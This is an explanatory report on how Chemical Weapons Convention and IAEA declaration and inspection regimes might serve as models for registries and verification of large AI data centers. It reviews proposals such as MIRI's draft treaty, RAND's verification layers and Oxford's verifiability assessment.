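# Chemical and nuclear facility declarations as models for a registry of AI data centers

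## How the chemical and nuclear regimes work, and what a compute registry would be

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997, and the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) require governments to report civilian industrial sites to an outside body and admit its inspectors. Many of these sites are ordinary businesses, such as plastics makers and nuclear power plants. Several researchers now propose similar rules for the large data centers that train and run AI systems. The resulting list is called a compute registry, "compute" meaning computing power.

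Both existing systems work in four steps:

1. A threshold decides who reports. The rules draw a line, usually an amount of material, and a site above it must report.
2. A national office collects the reports from industry and sends them to the international body as the government's formal declaration.
3. Inspectors from the international body visit the site and compare it with the declaration. These visits are routine and imply no accusation.
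4. Suspicion has a procedure of its own: a rarer kind of inspection (a "challenge" inspection under the CWC, a "special" one under nuclear safeguards) for cases where someone believes that a declaration is false or incomplete.

An American chemical plant adds up what it made during the year and, if the total passes the declaration threshold, files a declaration with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The United States then submits an annual declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which may send inspectors. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a web page for companies, explains that a plant whose production has fallen below the inspection threshold can file a form by mid-December to avoid a possible inspection in the first three months of the next year, before the OPCW receives the new figures.

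### What the chemical treaty bans and what it leaves legal

Over 190 states belong to the CWC. Article I of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* forbids them ever to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. They must also destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The treaty created the OPCW to make sure they comply.

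The definition of a chemical weapon is the part of the chemical regime that matters most for AI. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Banning phosgene outright would have closed a large industry, so the drafters based the ban on intended use.

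The same substance can be legal in one company's hands and a weapon in another's, so a government's promise means little unless somebody checks how much of it a plant makes and where it goes. This is why the treaty's rules also cover legal industry. According to BIS, inspections aim to verify the declaration, confirm that the activity is commercial, check that no undeclared chemicals from the treaty's most dangerous list are present, and make sure that nobody has diverted listed chemicals.

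### Weapons factories and ordinary plants

People who cite the CWC as a model for AI often run together two sets of rules that have little in common.

Articles III and V deal with weapons factories. The treaty defines a weapons factory as any equipment, and the building housing it, designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 for the last stage of making a warfare agent or for filling munitions. (It makes a few exceptions, including one small plant per country for permitted work on such agents.) When a government joins, it must immediately stop activity at its weapons factories. It must declare them within 30 days, close them within 90 days and begin destroying them within a year. The original members had ten years to finish. Nobody may build a new weapons factory. A government can ask to convert one to peaceful use, but only in "exceptional cases of compelling need", and the converted plant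 must be no easier to turn back to weapons than any other peaceful plant.

Article VI, which covers everyone else, gives each member a right to make and trade toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In exchange, the member must declare the relevant plants every year and open them to inspection. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and their civilian use. A fourth group consists of plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals with equipment that could still be relevant to weapons. Plants under Article VI keep operating, and the OPCW must avoid "undue intrusion" into their business. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, calls this the non-proliferation or industry verification side of the treaty.

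The two sides also have separate records. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the destruction of declared stockpiles ended in July 2023. This is evidence that governments will dismantle weapons they have admitted to owning, but not that visits to ordinary factories would catch a government that was cheating. Evidence for that would have to come from the Article VI work, which in 2024 came to 200 inspections: 11 at sites handling chemicals on the most dangerous schedule, 42 and 10 at sites for the other two schedules, and 137 at plants whose products are on no schedule.

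A registry would cover data centers that keep running, so the comparable part of the Chemical Weapons Convention is Article VI. The law has no AI equivalent of a chemical weapons factory, because no treaty has defined a type of AI facility that everyone must close.

### Nuclear safeguards

The nuclear rules are based on a different bargain, set out in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material. The treaty allows civilian nuclear power and does not ban enriching uranium or separating plutonium from spent fuel, although both can yield material for a bomb.

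Nuclear inspectors face a version of the chemical problem, because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel is lawful, but much the same centrifuges could make bomb material. The IAEA relies mainly on bookkeeping. The state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, the operator records what comes in and goes out, and inspectors take measurements to check that the records match the stock. The threshold in step one is very low here, so a state reports nearly all its nuclear material, though states with little or none can get lighter duties.

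By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with it at the end of June 2025. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

IAEA safeguards are also uneven. The five nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary agreements, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that the agency does not have access to all their nuclear facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards on particular items. Three non-nuclear-weapon members of the treaty had not brought their required agreements into force by the end of 2024, according to Energy Jobline (2025), a jobs site that carried a summary of the IAEA's findings. The CWC makes no such division between members. The United States files declarations, and UNODA records that China received its 500th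 industry inspection in 2024. Both countries are nuclear-weapon states and the two leading AI powers, so a registry that copied the NPT's structure would have the least reach in the two countries where it mattered most.

### Chips, clusters and why compute looks countable

Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, do most of the computing in an AI data center. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026), a guide by lawyers for operators, mentions their use in machine learning, scientific computing and the processing of large datasets. A cluster is a group of GPUs, often many thousands, connected by fast links so that they can share one job.

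A cluster does two main jobs for AI. In *training*, it feeds a model huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. A large training run can occupy a cluster for weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call *inference*, means using the resulting numbers to answer requests. The same chips can do either job, and the operator switches jobs by loading different software.

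AI systems need data and algorithms as well as chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the usual reasons for building a registry around the chips. The board is a panel of scientists whose views are not those of the UN. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical and hard to hide. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a chip can be in only one place, and an authority can withhold it. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Finally, compute comes in units that can be counted.

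Anyone with an accurate inventory of a data center's chips can calculate its total computing capacity. American export rules rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for one data center or several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a calculation by TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP each.

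The inventory has to be declared, because an outsider who knows a site's electricity use can do little more than check whether a declared number of chips is plausible. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, judged it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power consumption alone. The Scientific Advisory Board adds that developers can rent capacity in another country, which defeats checks based on where the hardware is. I would call compute "countable" in a narrower sense than advocates do. It is easy to add up once someone has declared it, and much easier to check than a dataset. A count also doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

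### What a compute registry would be, and whether anyone has one

A compute registry would be an official list of large AI computing sites, with each site's declared location, owner, operator, number and type of chips, and maximum power draw. Some versions would add the workload, meaning the job the chips are doing, or the customers who rent them. A national registry would stop at step two of the pattern above. In an international one, governments would pass the entries to a common body that could check them.

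As of late November 2026, no treaty provides for a registry of AI data centers, and no government appears to keep one that covers chips across all its large AI sites. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, treat an AI treaty as hypothetical and leave aside whether American and Chinese politics would allow it. The United States came close to a national registry in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

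Malaysia's plan is currently the closest to a compute registry. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November that the government was considering a law that would tell it who operates each data center, where it is and how many GPUs it has. Malaysia wants to show Washington that restricted American chips stay in the country, so the list would be narrower than a full count. The trade minister later said that operators would have to declare only the GPUs that fall under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The same article reports that a data center bill is expected to reach Parliament in 2027, and quotes an analyst who doubts that firms that only rent out space and power know who uses the machines. The minister has not said whether anyone would inspect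 the sites or ask for serial numbers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

California already has a law that sets up a "registry process" for data centers, according to the local broadcaster KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026). The registry covers buildings and their energy use. Operators must report location, size and fuel consumption to the state energy commission, which will publish the figures only in anonymous totals, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026) adds electrical capacity and water to the list. Neither account includes chips or workloads, and the law exempts publicly funded national security facilities. A bill in Congress would require AI data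 centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

Two other measures could be mistaken for a compute registry. New York opened a portal in November 2026 where the largest AI developers must register, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes a list of companies that does not include their computing sites. The BIS rule with the 12 million TPP threshold requires a license to export chips for data centers that would give that much computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The rule will produce records on some foreign sites, but none on a data center in Virginia that serves American customers.

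These schemes suggest that governments can make data centers report when they have a reason to ask, and that each scheme collects only the information its purpose requires. For example, a scheme might collect megawatts for grid planners or chip numbers for customs officers. The purpose of a registry modeled on the CWC would be to help rule out some forbidden activity, and governments have not agreed on what that activity is.

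Even with an agreed ban, an inspector would struggle to tell whether a data center was complying. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while one GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. This contrast somewhat understates the ambiguity at chemical sites, since most OPCW industry inspections go to plants whose products are not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and whose equipment has ordinary uses. Still, an inspector at such a plant can look for traces of a warfare agent, and an IAEA inspector can measure uranium, whereas the racks in a data center look the same whichever model they are training. The practical question is therefore which features of the chemical and nuclear rules still work when inspectors cannot tell a building's purpose from its layout.

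## The case for copying the chemical and nuclear model

People who want to copy nearly all of the chemical and nuclear rules argue that chips, like uranium, are physical goods that few companies can make, and that anyone running a dangerous number of them needs a large site. They accept that a rack of chips looks the same whatever it computes, but they want governments to list the hardware, keep it where inspectors can reach it, and make operators show what they are using it for.

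The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published it in November 2025. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

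This goal makes the draft stricter than the treaties it copies. Analysts generally credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so a record like the NPT's would count as failure.

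### What the MIRI draft would require

The draft's central ban forbids training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and training data in advance, and could begin only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

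Nobody can count a run's FLOP from outside the building, so the draft controls the chips as well. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to be in a facility declared to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly by working back from the training limits. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

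Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. It would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days, whereas the CWC requires industry declarations once a year. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for the Technical Body's approval. A broken chip would stay in the register until the Technical Body had certified its destruction. These rules are closer to the IAEA's bookkeeping than to the CWC, since they require governments to track each item from place to place.

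Governments could require chips to be gathered into declared sites without nationalizing them. A large data center could stay where it is and remain privately owned, with monitors inside. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments couldn't spread their chips over more sites than inspectors could cover, and the draft suggests that each site should be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights.

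Monitors would then continuously check what the chips were doing, using cameras, power readings, reruns of declared jobs and other methods. If the Technical Body still couldn't rule out a forbidden use, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft thus addresses the problem of identical hardware by resolving doubt against the operator. If a visit leaves OPCW inspectors unsure about a chemical plant, they have no comparable power to close it.

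The draft also restricts research, for a reason that has no parallel in chemistry. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability threefold every year. At that rate, a threshold would have to fall about 240-fold in five years to keep covering models of the same ability, and consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. They would therefore ban work on more efficient training methods and on faster AI chips. They call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they don't think the limits on chips can last without it.

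### Do the precedents support it?

Scher and colleagues cite historical precedents for each substantive article. They caution that a precedent shows governments can put a mechanism in place, but not that the mechanism would work for AI.

| Article | What it would do | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ban the development of superintelligence | NPT; the protocol against blinding laser weapons |
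| III | Set up a council, initially the US and China, and a technical body | US–Soviet missile treaties; the IAEA's Board of Governors |
| IV | Cap the size of training runs | The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests (1974); warship limits (1922) |
| V | Declare chip clusters and gather them into monitored sites | Site data and inspections under the START I missile treaty; 97 declared chemical weapons production facilities; over 700 nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring |
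| VI | Track new chips from the factory | Thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants; nuclear export controls |
| VII | Monitor chips in use | IAEA cameras and seals; resident inspectors at American nuclear plants |
| VIII | Restrict some AI research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; scientists' voluntary limits on DNA experiments (1975) |
| IX | Check on researchers | A center that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work; IAEA interviews |
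| X | Pool intelligence, protect whistleblowers, allow challenge inspections | The CWC's challenge inspections; IAEA secrecy rules |

Governments' declarations of 97 chemical weapons factories under Article V are good evidence that they will tell an international body where their most sensitive sites are, which supports a duty to declare. The declarations are no guide to monitoring a lawful industry, because governments had to shut the factories down and inspectors had to confirm that they could no longer make weapons. A data center on MIRI's register would keep running, and inspectors would have to confirm, day after day, that it was running only permitted jobs.

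The CWC does have a record of monitoring lawful industry, through routine inspections of commercial plants under Article VI. The precedents given for the draft's Article V omit these inspections, which would have supported the argument better than the weapons factories do.

The nuclear sites are a closer match, because most are lawful and still operating. The IAEA also does much of its monitoring remotely, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment. But the United States and China, which would run the AI agreement, accept IAEA safeguards only voluntarily, so neither has been subject to the full system that the draft would have them impose on each other.

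START I supports the case for inspections, since the United States and the former Soviet states carried out hundreds of missile inspections on each other's territory in the treaty's first few years. As examples of inspecting private businesses, Scher and colleagues cite the two government inspectors stationed at every American commercial nuclear plant and the officials who must be present when a slaughterhouse operates. These inspectors work for the company's own government, which is much easier for a company to accept than inspection by a rival government.

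The nearest precedent for a rival's constant presence is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It let inspectors continuously monitor the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh vehicles and in some cases X-ray them, but they could not enter the plants. Gate checks at a data center would help show whether chips were leaving, but would reveal little about what the chips inside were computing. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring would also require people or devices on the premises.

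### A pause button, and an IAEA built in phases

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, first published June 2025) names the CWC and the nuclear regime as models for a "Compute Pause Button". Most of the group are independent researchers, and one works at the campaign group PauseAI. Their plan would stop training runs above a set size by controlling access to chips. A global registry would track chips through the supply chain, and sellers would check their customers' identity, as banks do.

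Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. Governments first write the rules, as they write a tax code. They then enforce the rules partly in advance, as when an employer withholds tax from wages, and partly through audits afterwards. OPCW inspections of industry are a form of audit. Advance enforcement would rely on chips that stop working above a computing cap or without a valid license. Nobody can build a chemical reactor that blocks production of a forbidden compound, so AI could prove easier to control than chemistry in this respect. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, aren't ready.

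A registry is much better suited to the proposal's limit on a cluster's speed than to its limit on the total computing used in a training run. To apply a speed limit, such as 10²⁰ operations per second, an inspector needs only an accurate count of the chips. To apply a limit of 10²⁵ operations to one training run, the inspector must also know which job the chips were doing and for how long. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limits as better algorithms let models reach the same test scores with less computing. This would be less drastic than MIRI's research ban, but the experts would always be reacting to models that already exist.

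The pause button and the MIRI draft treaty are not independent endorsements. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from a 2024 paper by MIRI researchers, including Aaron Scher, who is also a lead author of the treaty.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a more gradual plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted online in July 2025). An International AI Agency would spread the benefits of AI and check that countries regulate it properly. As an incentive, a companion "Secure Chips Agreement" would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips.

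The agency would grow in five phases:

1. National institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes build up an international network.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries follow them.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centers.

In Belfield's plan, the part that most resembles the OPCW comes last, whereas the CWC created its inspectorate in the treaty itself. A registry would come much sooner, because the chips agreement starts with unique identification numbers and a list of top-end chips, followed by random audits. Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades. This order is the plan's most useful feature for anyone who wants a registry, because governments could start the list long before they agreed to admit foreign inspectors.

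### What supporters assume

All three plans depend on large AI sites being few and easy to see. The best numbers come from Belfield, who reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. He admits that his proposals would be much less appealing if developers learned to train leading models with far less computing or across scattered sites. *Proving the Negative*, a skeptical article in War on the Rocks, acknowledges that data centers and their power sources are visible.

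Visibility depends on size, however. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that intelligence services could probably locate those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100, but their own threshold is 16. Physical visibility therefore supports a registry of very large sites but does little to support the one MIRI wants, which would depend on sales records, police work and informants.

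Supporters also assume that companies can tolerate inspection. Chemical and nuclear firms do, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to bind American companies to the CWC. But OPCW visits to commercial plants are occasional and check declarations about chemicals. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a monitored run would have to show officials its code and training data, then wait for approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The chemical industry's experience suggests that companies could tolerate a registry and periodic visits, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept a foreign veto over their next product.

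A modest system may also grow stricter over time, and the history of nuclear arms control gives this hope some support. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a full nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, according to War on the Rocks. They settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, but in 1974 they agreed to limit the size of those tests. The NPT took effect in 1970, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material in countries that accept the rules.

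Belfield argued in September 2024 that the first steps had been taken, including the American requirement to report large data centers. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement four months later.

Supporters have some political momentum. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, which runs an inspection system of this kind, argued that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. In November Robinson called for a pause in AI and "proper governance structures" (The Journal, *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*). Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

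It is harder to say whether the United States and China would join. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can limit how companies develop and release advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

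RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a mathematical model in which two rivals first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries. In each period after that, they choose whether to comply with a deal, race openly or cheat in secret, until one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. A government that can't see into its own industry can't prove that it is complying, so the paper recommends compute registries and facility audits as a matter of national security, even before any treaty exists. This is a better argument for starting a registry now than most of the treaty precedents provide.

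The same model is an argument against a slow build-up. Once the rivals believe that AGI is close, little time remains to punish cheating, so the threat of detection deters less. Nuclear inspection had decades to improve, but if RAND's model is right, an AI agency that left data center inspections to its fifth phase might begin them just as their deterrent effect was weakening.

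## The case for borrowing only some of its parts

Belfield notes that governments took thirteen years after founding the IAEA to agree on its model text for inspections. Rivals racing toward AGI may not have that long. Some researchers would borrow the agency's bookkeeping without its reliance on visits, because they doubt that inspectors could do at a data center what they do at a nuclear plant. They want operators to declare their hardware and outsiders to check the declarations against other evidence.

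Their main doubt is that a computation, unlike uranium, leaves inspectors nothing to weigh or measure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws the same contrast. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as skilled as the people who run them, but anyone judging what an AI system can do needs to be about as capable as the people or AI system under inspection.

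The strongest argument is that an AI registry can borrow the accounts used in nuclear safeguards but not the physical measurement that shows whether those accounts are true. A data center operator can list its chips as a nuclear operator lists its fuel rods.

### Krawec's 24 tools

Debates about an "IAEA for AI" usually compare whole institutions, but Christina Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines the agency's methods one at a time. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an AI equivalent of the agency.

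The IAEA reviews each country's nuclear program about once a year, using the government's own reports, information the agency collects itself (mostly through inspections), and other sources such as news stories and other governments. Staff compare these sources, so a false report has to match the other evidence to go unnoticed. Krawec listed 24 tools that supply this information and looked for counterparts to each in AI model development and computing hardware. She then assessed four kinds of feasibility: technical (how complex the tool would be to build), institutional (whether one party could do it alone), political (who would be willing and able to do it), and temporal (whether it could start within about a year or would take far longer).

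Of the three tools she discusses at length, she rated the IAEA's Open Source Information System highest. It is an internal database of public information. Software searches the web for nuclear keywords and adds new material twice a day, including news, journal articles, company announcements and social media posts. It tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, which takes each of them between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could collect model releases, patent filings and shipping records for chips. She rated the tool highest mainly because independent researchers could build and publish such a version without anyone's consent.

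Krawec gave voluntary reporting a medium rating. Governments can give the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as extra trade data, or report monthly when only annual reports are required. In her AI version, companies would publish more than they have to about the computing power they use, known cases of misuse, or outside audits. Leading developers already publish "system cards" that describe their models' abilities and risks. But the scheme would work only while companies chose to take part. Krawec suggests that warnings of new legislation might persuade them.

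The physical inventory listing, the tool closest to a compute registry, received the low rating. The IAEA's bookkeeping relies on this itemized list of material. Krawec's equivalent for AI is a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a developer or data center operator would confidentially list its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. She calls the idea conceptually sound. It scored low because no international body has the power to demand the list, and she doesn't suggest that the chips would be hard to count.

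A national registry would face a much smaller obstacle, because a government needs only a law to make operators report to it. Malaysia is considering such a law. Krawec's low rating is therefore best read as a judgment about the prospects for an international agency, and it is no reason for governments to delay a registry at home.

Krawec's ratings also measure only how easily someone could set up a tool. None of her four tests covers whether the tool would catch a cheat, and tools that are easier to set up may well be less useful. A public database would contain mostly what companies announced or failed to hide. The IAEA uses its database to check what governments declare, but an AI database built on its own would have no declarations to check. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete and recommends combining open sources with voluntary disclosures and with third-party work such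 as measurements, inspections or compute monitoring.

### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, sets out what verification would have to achieve. It starts from the practice of the IAEA, which checks that a country's declaration is correct (what it contains is true) and complete (it leaves nothing out). The paper adapts this to AI as two tasks: showing that the declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and showing that there are no undeclared uses. "Large-scale" here means thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

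Verifying a declared use means checking whether the chips did the job the operator declared and whether that job follows the rules, for example whether the model has passed a required safety test.

The questions about undeclared uses are whether the operator also used its declared chips for something else and whether anyone has a large cluster that they haven't declared.

Ruling out undeclared uses is the half of the task that most resembles nuclear safeguards, because the IAEA also has to check that nobody has diverted material from a known plant or kept a hidden stock. Checking that the operator did the declared job corresponds to the IAEA's test of correctness, although a data center inspector has no material to weigh. Baker and colleagues had to add the question about following the rules, which the IAEA's two-part test doesn't cover.

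Counting chips resembles counting nuclear material only up to a point. Diverting plutonium leaves a plant's stock short, but a data center operator could spend a month on a forbidden training run and still have every chip in its rack when inspectors count them. Inspectors would also have to account for the chips' time, by comparing the work the operator declared with the work the machines did. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that work from outside, for example by measuring power draw, but the method has unsolved technical problems.

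How much a registry helps therefore depends on the rule being enforced. A treaty that only capped the computing power each party could own would need declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters, but no checks on what the chips were doing. A treaty that banned certain kinds of AI would need much more. Baker and colleagues warn that any such verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will target the easiest check to beat. An excellent chip registry would do little to enforce a ban on certain training runs if nobody could check the jobs that operators declared.

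Declaring ownership is also less sensitive than declaring use. A declaration of use could contain a company's models, data and code, while a declaration of ownership mostly describes its data centers. Even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, or "layers", for checking the declarations. Three are technical and rely on features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, or sensors combined with reruns of declared jobs. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The tools that most people associate with the IAEA, such as inspections for hidden clusters, cameras and checks of a building's design, are among 15 supplementary methods that Baker and colleagues consider too limited to answer any of the questions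 fully or too easy to evade.

Inspectors would still visit to check where samples of chips are and whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) seems more favorable to visits. It classes physical inspection as deployable now, with the strongest precedent of any method, but warns that inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Both assessments can be right, because governments could send inspectors to data centers now, but a determined cheat could probably mislead them.

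### What would do the inspector's job

Harack, Trager and colleagues give the most optimistic account of a replacement in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by researchers at the University of Oxford. They sorted possible AI agreements by whether governments could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
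|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The report's central claim is that the answer for data centers changes from "no" to "yes." Harack and colleagues reached it using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military and intelligence uses.

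The scheme needs either new monitoring hardware in data centers or security features that some leading chips already have, plus a neutral data center that the parties would build and guard together. As a job ran, the equipment would produce short codes that could later be used to verify the job's data and software without revealing them. If the parties wanted to check the job, the operator would send the files to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the codes, test them against the rules and release only the results. The parties would also have to inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously, so inspectors would still need to enter the buildings.

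Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install the separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. But they say the cost, difficulty and time needed to deploy the network-based version of the full scheme at scale are open questions.

Baker and colleagues write that precise monitoring might require one device for every AI chip, and Nvidia alone was on course to ship an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Relying on the chips' own security features could cost far more if those features proved too weak, because replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, research grants in 2024 for one prominent family of monitoring devices came to $4.1 million.

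The Oxford forecast is therefore a judgment about what governments could achieve if they paid for it. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. Five years may also be too long if RAND's model of deterrence between rivals is right.

### Who would run the system

Even if devices do most of the monitoring, someone has to control them, read the data and follow up. Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University looked for guidance in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They distinguished three models: governments inspect each other, the treaty creates a new inspectorate, or the parties use an existing organization's inspectors.

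In treaties between two countries, governments inspected each other 95% of the time, and an organization supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, an organization supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time. These organizations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of governments that inspected each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate and rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. The inspectorate would copy the OPCW's way of working with industry, and its monitoring would be modeled on the organization that watches for nuclear tests, which has a network of 337 facilities. The AI network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, as well as data that companies volunteered. Inspectors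 would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member government asked.

The figures give this design only modest support. They come from a two-day research event and show which arrangements governments chose, not which ones caught cheats. In addition, the nuclear test network detects explosions, which are physical events. Grid data might reveal a large undeclared data center but shows little about what a declared one is computing, so the proposed network would help most with Baker and colleagues' search for hidden clusters.

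Staffing could be a problem under any of these plans. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to the Uppsala group, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Replacing visits with devices would not solve this, since the agency would still need similar experts to design the tests and interpret the results.

### Concessions and disagreements

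Supporters of partial borrowing and those who would copy nearly everything agree that hardware is the best thing to count and that inspectors will need some access to buildings. The two groups overlap, as Aaron Scher is both a lead author of the MIRI draft treaty and an author of the Oxford report. Supporters of partial borrowing also concede to people who reject the nuclear comparison that a nuclear-style visit can't show what a cluster is computing and that rules on data center computations can't be verified today.

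Researchers disagree about how far checks should rely on people. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as three full layers of checking, though they admit that the reliability of these methods is unclear. Harack and colleagues would use such methods in support but would not let an agreement depend on them. The disagreement matters because governments could use these methods sooner than any others.

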